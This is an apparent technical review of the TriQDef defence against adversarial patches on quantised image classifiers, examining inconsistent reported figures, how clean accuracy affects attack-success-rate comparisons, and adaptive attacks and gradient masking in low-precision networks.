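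In an earlier preprint of the TriQDef paper, Guesmi and colleagues give different ranges, an increase of 1.6% to 2.3% for TriQDef and 25% to 27% for PBAT, although the tables have the same LaVAN and GAP results as the final version. The same ranges appear in the text of the QADT-R paper, where they fit the 32-bit results. The researchers may have reused the sentence without updating it.

The wider gap under GAP is probably a real weakness, because the unseen GAP patches weren't stronger in general. DWQ gives little protection against patches, so it can serve as a rough control, and its ASR under GAP on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 1.2 points between familiar and unseen patches. At 2 bits, TriQDef's advantage over DWQ was 17% smaller on unseen patches, while PBAT's was 74% smaller. TriQDef therefore generalises much better than PBAT under GAP, but not as well as the paper's text suggests.

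### Whether the unseen patches influenced the tuning

Guesmi and colleagues tried several settings for the weights in their loss, and an appendix gives the accuracy on clean and patched CIFAR-10 images for each. With the setting they chose, accuracy at 32 bits falls from 85.2% on clean images to 54.86% on patched ones, a relative fall of 35.6%. The relative fall is 33.4% at 5 bits, 29.2% at 4 and 27.3% at 2. These figures are within 0.1 percentage points of TriQDef's published ASRs on unseen LaVAN patches (35.6%, 33.3%, 29.1% and 27.3%).

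The match suggests that the published ASR is the relative fall in accuracy, a definition the paper doesn't state. It also suggests that the appendix reports results on the unseen patches. If the researchers used those results to choose the weights, the patches were new to the training but not to the tuning, so the ASRs on them are probably too low. They may instead have chosen the setting in some other way and filled in the table afterwards. (The clean accuracies there are also the ones the paper gives elsewhere for ImageNet, which makes the table harder to interpret.)

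Depending on the setting, the relative fall in accuracy at 2 bits ranges from 27.3% for the chosen setting to 45.9% for the worst one. With an ASR of 45.9%, TriQDef's relative reduction against PBAT would be 30%, below the claimed 40%. The worst setting has α = 0.5 and β = 1.0, the values that the main text gives for edge overlap and texture similarity. The appendix describes α and β as weights for making patches, so they may be different quantities with the same letters, and anyone trying to reproduce the results would need to know whether they are.

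### Whether the comparison is fair to the other defences

The main results don't include an undefended network tested on the same unseen patches. Guesmi and colleagues report attack success rates (ASRs) for undefended 2-bit networks elsewhere, and the table lists these beside the ASRs on unseen patches, in per cent. The ImageNet range covers three patch areas.

| 2-bit network and attack | No defence | PBAT | DWQ | TriQDef |
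|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, LaVAN | 73.1 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 27.3 |
| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, GAP | 47.9 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 25.5 |
| ResNet-34 on ImageNet, LaVAN | 50.4 to 56.3 | 64.6 | 60.2 | 30.7 |

In the last two rows, PBAT and DWQ appear to be worse than no defence. They may be, but the patches may also differ. The undefended networks were tested on patches made at 32 bits, while the other rates average over several generation settings, and the GAP results may not use the same goal. The choice of baseline also affects how much TriQDef appears to help. Under GAP, its ASR is 37.7 points below PBAT's but only 22.4 points below the undefended network's.

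The paper also compares TriQDef with undefended versions of eight other networks under LaVAN, but does not specify whether the patches were unseen. At 2 bits, TriQDef lowered the ASR by 52 to 60 points on four CIFAR-10 networks and by 23 to 29 points on four ImageNet networks. These results make it less likely that TriQDef's advantage comes only from being compared with weak defences.

If PBAT was run as the QADT-R paper describes, it was also trained more narrowly than TriQDef, at a fixed bit-width rather than on patches at five bit-widths. A fairer comparison would train PBAT with TriQDef's patches, all five quantisers and the same staged training, but without the penalties. This would show how much of the improvement comes from the penalties and how much from more varied training.

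The results give DWQ's ASR at fixed bit-widths, so they leave out the effect of its random choice of precision. This effect is probably small for a patch made in advance. If DWQ chose among the four tested bit-widths with equal probability, its ASR on unseen LaVAN patches on CIFAR-10 would average 81.2%, and no other mix of the four could bring it below 76.3%. The random choice could help more against PatchAttack, which relies on consistent responses to its queries.

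The baseline figures also seem to come from the QADT-R paper, with some labels changed. For LaVAN, seven of the eight PBAT and DWQ rows have the same values as in that paper, but with the old 8-bit result listed under 5 bits. For example, PBAT's ASR on unseen CIFAR-10 patches at 5 bits is 71.4% in the QADT-R paper and 73.7% in the TriQDef paper. Using the older figure would reduce TriQDef's lead from 40.4 to 38.1 points, which hardly affects the conclusion. It matters more whether the researchers tested TriQDef on the same unseen patches as the older baselines.

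The comparison leaves out QADT-R, whose published results are better than TriQDef's. On unseen LaVAN patches, QADT-R's ASR is 5.5 to 8.4 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 to 7.4 points lower on ImageNet at the bit-widths both papers tested. But QADT-R's results conflict, with ASRs of both 21.0% and 33.9% for the complete defence on unseen CIFAR-10 patches at 2 bits. If the figures from the test of its components are right, TriQDef does better at 4 and 2 bits, so the published results don't establish which defence is stronger.

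### Figures that need an explanation

The test of TriQDef's components should show what each penalty contributes. The table gives ASRs on CIFAR-10 under LaVAN, in per cent.

| Version | Patches | 32-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without FDP | Familiar | 65.2 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 55.9 |
| Without FDP | Unseen | 65.2 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 55.9 |
| Without GPDP | Familiar | 43.2 | 41.7 | 39.4 | 37.6 |
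| Without GPDP | Unseen | 48.8 | 46.9 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Complete | Familiar | 32.4 | 30.2 | 28.4 | 26.2 |
| Complete | Unseen | 35.6 | 33.3 | 29.1 | 27.3 |

The two rows without FDP are identical, and the same is true on ImageNet. Eight exact matches between different sets of patches are very unlikely, so one set of values is probably a copy of the other. If all the values were correct, the network without FDP would have no generalisation gap, and adding the penalty would have created one.

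The network without FDP also does worse than PBAT on familiar patches, with an ASR of 55.9% against 39.7% at 2 bits. This is surprising because both train on patches. On ImageNet, removing GPDP gives an ASR 6 to 7 points lower on unseen patches than on familiar ones. There is no result with both penalties removed, though it would be the most useful one for judging the theory behind TriQDef.

PBAT's ImageNet results are also odd. Its ASRs on familiar LaVAN patches are 53.4% at 32 bits and 37.1% at 2 bits. The same two numbers appear as its robust accuracies in a comparison on ResNet-50, where TriQDef scores 78.3% and 65.8%. Lower is better for ASR but worse for robust accuracy. The networks also differ, so the match could be a coincidence, but that is unlikely. The preprint has a shorter version of this comparison without PBAT, so the researchers may have taken the figures from the wrong table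 when they added it.

DWQ's results on familiar CIFAR-10 patches are also the same under LaVAN and DPR (87.9%, 82.4%, 77.2% and 76.4%). At least one set is probably wrong, but DWQ does badly in every patch test, so a correction is unlikely to change its ranking.

The description of the training changed between the preprint and the final paper, but the attack success rates that appear in both are the same. The preprint's loss has no term for classifying patched images correctly, and its list of bit-widths leaves out 8. In the preprint, each lower-bit model starts from the weights of a higher-bit one, whereas the final paper specifies shared weights with no copying. The final version may just describe the original experiment more fully, since a change in training should have changed the results at least slightly.

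These problems make the smaller differences unreliable, including the contribution of each penalty, but they don't show that TriQDef fails. Its lead over PBAT on unseen patches is around 30 to 50 points in most tests, far more than a few misplaced numbers would explain.

### Code, reviews and replication

Readers could answer most of these questions if they had the code. Guesmi and colleagues' project page has the abstract, the list of contributions and a citation, but no mention of code. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

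Acceptance at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is some evidence of quality, but reviewers rarely rerun experiments. During the 2026 review process, ICLR learned on 27 November 2025 of a bug in OpenReview, the website that hosts its reviews, and of a leaked dataset covering 10,000 submissions. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment that left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores. There is no sign that this affected TriQDef, but it is a reason to give that year's review scores less weight than usual.

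A replication could start with ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, which is small enough for most laboratories. It would compare an undefended network, PBAT trained at all five bit-widths, and TriQDef with and without its penalties on the same new patches. Adding a 3-bit quantiser to each trained network would provide the missing test of deployment at an unseen bit-width.

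## How clean accuracy changes the comparison between defences

TriQDef's published attack success rates (ASRs) appear to be relative drops in accuracy. This kind of ASR doesn't show how accurate the network was before the attack, so a defence's ASR can be low partly because the defence made the network worse at classifying ordinary images.

### How a worse network can have a lower ASR

Let A be a network's clean accuracy and R its robust accuracy. The relative fall in accuracy is

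ASR = (A − R) ÷ A

Multiplying both sides by A and rearranging gives

R = A × (1 − ASR)

Robust accuracy therefore depends on both clean accuracy and ASR. Suppose two defences produce these networks.

| Network | Clean accuracy (A) | Robust accuracy (R) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 60% | 33.3% |
| Y | 70% | 52% | 25.7% |

Network X classifies more images correctly than Y, both with and without a patch, but Y has the lower ASR. This is because Y's clean accuracy is 22% lower than X's in relative terms, while its robust accuracy is only 13% lower. The less accurate of two networks has the lower ASR whenever it trails the other by a larger percentage in clean accuracy than in robust accuracy.

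*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, and boundary error is the share that it misclassifies only when attacked. X has 10% natural error and 30% boundary error, so it gets 40% of attacked images wrong. Y has 30% natural error and 18% boundary error, so it gets 48% wrong. The ASR is the boundary error divided by clean accuracy, so Y's extra natural error doesn't count against it.

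The extreme case is a program that answers "lorry" for every picture. On CIFAR-10, its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%, so its ASR is zero. ASR is also zero if it counts changed predictions, or errors among images first classified correctly. A milder version of the problem could arise if a training penalty makes a network less responsive to everything in the image, including the object.

Reversals also occur in published results. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares several forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that use faint noise. The table gives each network's accuracies and the relative fall calculated from them, in per cent.

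| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.9 | 46.7 | 43.6 |
| Cons-AT | 83.4 | 47.7 | 42.8 |
| RAAT (their method) | 83.7 | 47.9 | 42.7 |
| TRADES | 79.7 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| MART | 77.9 | 46.7 | 40.1 |

MART has the lowest clean accuracy and ties with PGD-AT for the lowest robust accuracy, but it has the best ASR. RAAT has the highest clean and robust accuracy but ranks third by ASR.

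### TriQDef's accuracy under attack

Guesmi and colleagues give TriQDef's accuracy on clean and patched images in their appendix on loss weights. These are the percentages for the setting they chose.

| Bit-width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 85.2 | 54.9 | 35.6 |
| 5 | 78.1 | 52.0 | 33.4 |
| 4 | 75.1 | 53.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 72.5 | 52.7 | 27.3 |

The 2-bit network is 2 points less accurate under attack than the 32-bit network, even though its ASR is 8 points lower, which makes it look more robust. Out of 1,000 images, patches turn 303 of the 32-bit network's correct answers into errors, but only 198 of the 2-bit network's. The 2-bit network makes more errors in total because it gets 127 fewer images right without patches.

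These clean accuracies match the paper's ImageNet ones, so the two datasets may have been mixed up. The paper's CIFAR-10 accuracies are 89.4%, 83.3%, 78.2% and 75.8%, and multiplying them by 1 − ASR gives robust accuracies of 57.6%, 55.6%, 55.4% and 55.1%. Robust accuracy then falls by 2.5 points from 32 to 2 bits, so a mix-up wouldn't change the conclusion.

In the same appendix, the 5-bit network has a lower ASR with the weights α and β both at 1.0 than with the chosen setting (31.8% against 33.4%), but it also classifies fewer clean images (75.4% against 78.1%) and patched images (51.4% against 52.0%) correctly. The same happens at 32 and 4 bits. Guesmi and colleagues were right not to choose the weights by ASR alone at these bit-widths.

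Accounting for clean accuracy weakens the comparison with patch-based adversarial training (PBAT) much less. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for unseen LaVAN patches, converted to robust accuracy in per cent.

| Bit-width | PBAT, clean | TriQDef, clean | PBAT, robust | TriQDef, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 20.1 | 57.6 |
| 5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 21.5 | 55.6 |
| 4 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 25.1 | 55.4 |
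| 2 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 26.2 | 55.1 |

TriQDef has higher clean accuracy and a lower ASR than PBAT at every bit-width, so its robust accuracy must also be higher. At 2 bits, TriQDef's clean accuracy would have to drop to 36% for PBAT to match its robust accuracy. TriQDef's lead at 2 bits is 38.0 points in ASR but 28.9 points in robust accuracy, which means it classifies 289 more of every 1,000 patched images correctly. The ASR lead is equivalent to 380 fewer successful attacks per 1,000 images that the networks would classify correctly without the patch.

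This conversion assumes that the published ASR is the relative fall in accuracy, which seems likely from the numbers. If ASR were instead the error rate on all attacked images, robust accuracy at 2 bits would be 34.7% for PBAT and 72.7% for TriQDef, and the ranking would be the same.

The identity can also reveal inconsistent figures. On ImageNet, Guesmi and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 78.3% for a ResNet-50 with TriQDef under LaVAN at 32 bits. Even if the network classified every clean image correctly, its ASR would be only 21.7%, and with the clean accuracy they give for ResNet-34 it would be 8.1%. However, the published ASR for ResNet-34 is 35.0% on familiar patches. Either the larger network is far more robust or the two tests measured different things.

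### The reference for "preserving" clean accuracy

Whether TriQDef preserves high clean accuracy, as Guesmi and colleagues claim, depends on the network it is compared with. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy it loses relative to ordinary quantisation-aware training (QAT) at the same bit-width and relative to the undefended 32-bit network.

| Dataset and reference | 32-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
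|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same bit-width | 0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 32-bit network | 0 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 13.6 |
| ImageNet, same bit-width | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, 32-bit network | 0 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 12.7 |

A manufacturer whose chip runs only 2-bit networks should compare the defended network with an undefended one at the same bit-width, because that 2.4-point drop is the accuracy lost to the defence itself. Someone still deciding whether to quantise should look at the 13.6-point drop, which includes 11.2 points lost to quantisation. The paper's claim of a drop of "around 2%" fits the comparison at the same bit-width. Its claim to deviate from standard QAT by less than 1% is true only at 32 bits.

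A 2.4-point loss of clean accuracy raises the 2-bit network's error on clean images from 21.8% to 24.2%, which is 11% more errors. PBAT reduces clean accuracy slightly more, by 2.7 points. On 10,000 test images, this 0.3-point difference is too small to show reliably which defence reduces accuracy less.

The choice of reference model matters just as much for defences against faint noise. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard with that of several kinds of undefended model. The table gives the average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models defended against noise with a limit on how much it can change each colour value.

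| Reference | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best undefended model | 12.0 | 17.9 |
| Median undefended model | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| Same or similar architecture | 7.6 | 8.5 |

Adversarial training on ImageNet appears to lower clean accuracy by either 9 or 18 points, depending on the comparison. The architecture comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the defence, although Bunzel had to use a related architecture instead of the same one for 94 of the 184 models he could match. Using only exact matches on CIFAR-10 changes the average slightly, to 7.9 points.

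Bunzel's figures also cast doubt on the ImageNet accuracies in the TriQDef paper. The best undefended model on his list had reached 80.6% by 2018, but Guesmi and colleagues report 85.2% for a ResNet-34, a small network of an older design. They may have used a subset of the classes, or counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the model's top five predictions. Until they explain the figure, the ImageNet losses in percentage points are more useful than the accuracies.

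### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether making a network more robust must lower its accuracy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller changes to an image fooled the more accurate ones. According to one of its fitted curves, fooling a network with 80% accuracy takes about a third of the change needed at 60%. But it compared different architectures, so it can't establish that making a given network more robust lowers its accuracy.

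Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the data itself can force a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Suppose one strong feature of an image matches the label 95% of the time, and a thousand faint features are each weakly correlated with it. A network that adds up the faint features might be right almost every time, but an attacker who can shift each one slightly can make them all indicate the wrong label. A network that uses only the strong feature resists the attack and is right 95% of the time. In this example, no training method can produce a network that is both robust and right almost every time.

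*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness to features that help predict the class but are sensitive to small changes. Real photographs may contain many of these faint features. This explanation fits faint noise better than patches, since a patch completely replaces a few pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. A bold pattern in one corner could still easily fool a network that used none of the faint features.

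Zhang and colleagues treated the balance as something to adjust in training. Their method, TRADES, minimises the loss on clean images plus a penalty:

loss on clean image + β × (difference between the predictions for the clean and altered images)

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network gives both images the same class probabilities. A larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026) uses β = 6 on CIFAR-10, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

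*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues, in contrast, that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if any two images from different classes are far enough apart. For example, if they always differ by more than 2r, an attacker who can move an image by at most r can never turn two images of different classes into the same picture, so a classifier can correctly label every picture the attacker can produce.

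A similar argument applies to patches. If pasting patches onto two images of different classes can never make them identical, some classifier can label every patched image correctly. A 6 × 6 patch leaves 96.5% of a CIFAR-10 image intact, so this probably holds for most pairs. It fails if the patch can hide the only part that distinguishes one class from the other.

The existence of such a classifier doesn't mean that training can find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this with a "No Free Robustness" theorem, which covers a family of artificial datasets. One number in each example always has the same sign as the label, so a simple learner can use it to get perfect clean accuracy. A robust classifier also exists, but it has to rely on the other numbers, and the rule connecting them to the label can be arbitrary. Twenty binary numbers have about a million combinations,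 and knowing the labels of some doesn't help predict the labels of the rest. Photographs are surely more regular than this, so the theorem is a reason for caution about the 2020 argument, but it isn't evidence that robust image classifiers are out of reach.

Recent experiments suggest that better training can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that weakening the noise on training images near the boundary between classes hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy. Their method, RAAT, outperformed PGD-AT, another defence, by 0.8 points on clean images and 1.2 points under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was still more than 9 points below the 93.0% that Bunzel gives as the ordinary accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

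*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a much smaller loss. It trains networks on several noise strengths and varies how often clean images appear in training. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for two values of the weight on clean images, with noise limits on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Network and weight | Clean | Limit 1 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
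|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, weight 1 | 92.1 | 86.4 | 66.7 | 43.5 |
| ResNet18, weight 2 | 92.8 | 87.0 | 66.8 | 44.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10, weight 1 | 94.2 | 89.0 | 69.4 | 48.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10, weight 2 | 94.6 | 88.5 | 68.9 | 46.6 |

Doubling the weight improved the ResNet18 at every strength, but the WideResNet showed a trade-off, with higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. The ResNet18's clean accuracy of 92.8% is within half a point of Bunzel's ordinary figure. Its robust accuracy at limit 8 is about 3 points below RAAT's, though the two may have faced different attacks.

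On present evidence, defended networks usually lose some clean accuracy, but nobody has shown that this loss is unavoidable on natural images. Researchers therefore can't excuse a large loss as inevitable, and they need to measure the loss rather than assume it is small.

### Fairer ways to compare defences

The simplest remedy is to compare networks with the same clean accuracy, since ASR and robust accuracy then give the same ranking. Researchers can often match clean accuracy by adjusting a weight such as β. PBAT and TriQDef already have similar clean accuracy at 2 bits on CIFAR-10 (75.5% and 75.8%), so that row is the fairest comparison between them.

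Comparing defences with the same clean accuracy can also shrink an apparent improvement. Wang and colleagues' second method, RAAT++, has a clean accuracy of 79.7%, the same as TRADES. Under AutoAttack, RAAT++ has a robust accuracy of 47.5% and TRADES 47.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs. RAAT++ does better against weaker attacks, but AutoAttack's lower figures better indicate what an attacker could achieve.

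If the clean accuracies can't be matched, researchers can train each defence at several settings and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. A defence is better at the clean accuracies where its curve is higher. Bunzel recommends looking at both accuracies on such a plot and avoids combining them into one score, because doing so hides information.

Someone choosing a network still has to pick a point on the plot, and for that it helps to know how often attacks occur. If a share p of the images carry a patch, the expected accuracy is

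(1 − p) × A + p × R

Suppose an undefended network leads by a points on clean images and a defended one leads by r points on patched images. Their expected accuracies are equal when (1 − p) × a = p × r, so the break-even frequency is

p = a ÷ (a + r)

At 2 bits on CIFAR-10, the undefended ResNet-56 has a clean accuracy of 78.2% and a LaVAN ASR of 73.1%, which gives a robust accuracy of 21.1%. TriQDef has a clean accuracy of 75.8% and a robust accuracy of 55.1%. The undefended model therefore leads by 2.4 points on clean images (a), and TriQDef leads by 34.1 points on attacked images (r). The two are equally accurate overall when 6.6% of images, or about one in 15, are attacked, which is the break-even frequency.

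| Share of images with a patch | Undefended network | TriQDef |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| 1% | 77.6% | 75.6% |
| 6.6% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| 20% | 66.8% | 71.7% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 65.5% |

The result is approximate because the two networks may have faced different patches. PBAT has a much higher break-even frequency against the same undefended network. It is 34% with unseen patches and about 10% with familiar ones. A company that tested PBAT only on familiar patches would therefore think it worth using in many cases where it lowers overall accuracy.

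The best setting for TriQDef also depends on p. In the appendix, the setting with the worst ASR at 2 bits (45.9%) has a clean accuracy of 77.8% and an accuracy under attack of 42.1%, while the chosen setting has 72.5% and 52.7%. If fewer than a third of the images carry patches, the setting with the worst ASR makes fewer errors overall.

Any single score that combines accuracy and robustness weights one against the other, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. Wang and colleagues rank some methods by the mean of clean accuracy (A) and robust accuracy (R), which is the expected accuracy when half of all images are under attack. By this measure, KD+SWA beats RPAT on CIFAR-10, 66.9 to 66.5. They also report the harmonic mean, 2AR ÷ (A + R), which penalises a large gap between the two accuracies. RPAT wins on that score, 62.8 to 62.6.

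Expected accuracy counts all errors equally, but an error caused by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary one. If it does w times as much harm, the break-even frequency becomes a ÷ (a + w × r). With w = 100, TriQDef is worth using on the 2-bit network once about one image in 1,400 carries a patch.

The frequency p is also hard to estimate, because attackers choose their targets and may attack more often if they learn that a network is easy to fool. An average over many cameras can be misleading. If someone sticks a patch in front of one camera in a fleet of 10,000, p is 0.01% for the fleet but close to 100% for that camera until the patch is removed.

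## Attacks built against the defence, and guarantees that cover every patch

In a held-out test, researchers choose the patches and then measure how well a finished network withstands them. An attacker instead studies the finished network before choosing the patch, its size and the bit-width at which to make it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it targets is called an adaptive attack.

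A held-out test estimates a defended network's average attack success rate (ASR) over a fixed set of patches, while an attacker looks for the patch with the highest ASR among all those within the size limit. That patch depends on the network, so a designer can lower the average a lot without lowering the maximum. For example, if every test patch has sharp edges, a defence that trains the network to ignore sharp edges might reduce the measured ASR to 20%, but an attacker who has read the paper describing the defence could still try a smooth patch.

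### A record of broken defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that fixed attacks can badly overstate robustness. They examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks, and bypassed all of them.

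One of the thirteen, EMPIR, relied on quantisation. It combines the outputs of several networks running at different precisions, and its designers found it more robust than a full-precision network. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, report that a minor change to the attack's loss function was enough to defeat EMPIR.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on voting papers, describes the same pattern, in which defences pass tests with projected gradient descent (PGD) and its one-step version, FGSM, and later fall to adaptive attacks. These cases mostly concern faint noise, and the researchers chose which defences to attack, so the counts don't give a failure rate for patch defences. They do make a low ASR hard to trust if nobody has designed an attack against that defence.

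### Gradient masking in quantised networks

Many of these failures involved gradient masking. Rounding is an obvious cause, because its exact gradient gives an attack no direction to follow. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gradient is zero except at the jumps from one stored value to the next, where it is undefined.

The straight-through estimator treats rounding as if it changed nothing. This gives a usable gradient, but the gradient can point the wrong way. Take two activations, 0.20 and 0.48, in a network that can store only −1, 0 and 1. Both round to 0. Suppose the loss rises by 3 for each unit of the first activation and by 1 for each unit of the second. The estimator makes the first look three times as useful to an attacker. But if the attacker can raise each by only 0.05, the first still rounds to 0 and the loss doesn't change, while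 the second reaches 0.53, rounds to 1 and raises the loss by 1.

Errors of this kind probably matter most at very low precision. *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026) reports that training on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, stayed stable when a simulated chip converted signals at 8 or 4 bits but collapsed at 2 bits. The paper attributes the collapse to the gap between the estimated and true gradients. The experiment covered only training, but an attacker using the same estimator would face the same gap.

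Overconfidence can mask gradients too. When a network assigns probability p to the correct class, the gradient that reaches the pixels shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p. If the correct class leads each of nine others by 20 points of raw score, 1 − p is about 0.00000002, and the computer may round the gradient to zero. Even a network this confident about a picture can misclassify a slightly altered copy.

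Gupta and Ajanthan found this problem in binary networks, whose weights can only be −1 or 1. They rescaled the raw scores before computing the gradient, which doesn't change any prediction, and reran the same attack. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack can change each colour value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Network | Clean | PGD, one run | PGD, 20 runs | PGD with rescaled scores |
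|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.2 | 27.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.5 | 47.3 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.7 | 78.0 | 59.3 | 0.0 |

The last network had no adversarial training and no robustness, but on the usual test it would have scored among the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers ever published.

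Low precision doesn't always mask gradients. On ImageNet, where designers of binary networks usually keep the first and last layers at full precision, Gupta and Ajanthan saw no masking, and ordinary PGD succeeded completely. Rescaling lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained binary networks by only about 1 to 2 points.

Recent results at 8 bits disagree. *AERIAL* (2026) tested networks that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Accuracy fell to 22.5% under attacks computed directly on an 8-bit version, and to 22.7% under attacks carried over from the 32-bit version. The gradients of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.998, so rounding did little to mask the gradients that attacks use.

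Huckelberry and colleagues reached a different result on an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network built for microcontrollers. The strongest earlier attack that relied on the network's confidence scores lowered its accuracy from 85.3% to 65.6%. Attack images made on an imitation trained only on the network's answers lowered accuracy to 38.0%, even though the imitation agreed with the original on just 82% to 84% of pictures. The same approach did worse than existing attacks on full-precision networks, so its advantage was specific to quantised ones. They conclude that ill-suited attacks had created "an artificial impression of enhanced security".

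They blame gradient masking for the weak earlier attacks, but at least one of those was a random search that never computes a gradient. Coarse output scores seem a likelier explanation for that attack's weakness, since a small step towards an error may not change an 8-bit score. Under either explanation, the network was much easier to fool than the first tests suggested, which matters more for judging the defence than why those attacks were weak.

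### Standard warning signs

Evaluators look for results that would make no sense if the attack were working properly.

- An attack with less information does better. Someone who can compute gradients on the network could always ignore them and use a transferred patch, so a competent direct attack should do at least as well.
- Accuracy levels off above chance as the budget grows. With a limit of 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no network can do better than guess.
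- Accuracy rises when the budget grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports erratic behaviour of this kind in a VGG-16, along with gradients of exactly zero in two other networks.
- Extra steps barely help, although other attacks show that there are many errors left to find.
- Repeated runs from new random starts keep finding errors. In the VGG-16 with binary weights and activations, 20 runs lowered accuracy by another 19 points, so a single run was plainly too weak.

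A network can pass some of these checks and fail others. Gupta and Ajanthan's ResNet-18 with binary weights behaved normally as the noise limit rose, but extra attack steps didn't help, and noise transferred from a full-precision network worked better than the direct attack. Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to 0.4%, compared with 27.0% after one run of PGD. When the activations were binary as well, accuracy was 21.5% under Square Attack and 8.6% under PGD, so comparing the two would not have revealed a problem, even though the true accuracy under attack was again close to zero.

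AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its rankings, automates some of this. It runs two versions of APGD with different loss functions, an attack called FAB that looks for the nearest boundary between classes, and Square Attack. Its settings are fixed, so a designer can't weaken it by tuning it badly. The code still has to be sound, since Cinà and colleagues found one implementation of APGD far weaker than another. AutoAttack covers only faint noise, and it isn't adaptive because it is the same for every network.

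### QADT-R's results under faint noise

In their 2025 paper, Guesmi and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD to test existing training methods before proposing QADT-R. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two limits on how much each pixel can change, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Network | Clean | Limit 0.015 | Limit 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, full precision | 79.28 | 8.02 | 3.21 |
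| Ordinary training, QAT | 74.92 | 58.63 | 52.64 |
| Ordinary training, PTQ | 71.77 | 15.53 | 8.32 |
| Adversarial training, full precision | 78.25 | 75.30 | 74.53 |
| Adversarial training, QAT | 71.83 | 69.27 | 68.60 |
| Adversarial training, PTQ | 65.29 | 63.46 | 62.85 |

The second row looks like gradient masking. At a limit of 0.03, the QAT network keeps 70% of its clean accuracy, the PTQ network 12% and the full-precision network 4%. If rounding gave real protection, PTQ should benefit too, because it also rounds. The attack may have computed gradients through the simulated rounding for the QAT network but used the original network's gradients for the PTQ network, which could explain the difference.

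An earlier result from the same team makes the 52.64% figure harder to believe. In 2024, Guesmi and colleagues found that the accuracy of a ResNet-20 collapsed at every bit-width once the limit reached 0.03, in an experiment they presented as a test of transfer. If the noise did come from the 32-bit network, transferred noise defeated quantised networks that seem to survive a direct attack, which is the first warning sign in the list.

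To settle this, the researchers would need to run the noise made for the full-precision network through the QAT network and see whether accuracy falls below 52.64%, which would take little compute. Results for more steps, several random starts and larger limits would also help, but the table has only two limits and the paper doesn't report the other tests.

The table doesn't name the dataset used for the adversarially trained networks, but CIFAR-10 is more likely than ImageNet. The clean accuracy of 79.28% matches neither of the paper's other full-precision figures, 89.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85.2% on ImageNet. However, the same passage introduces a companion table on patches of 8 × 8 and 10 × 10 pixels, which reports an ASR of 88%. An 8 × 8 patch would cover only about 0.1% of an ImageNet picture, far too little to explain that rate.

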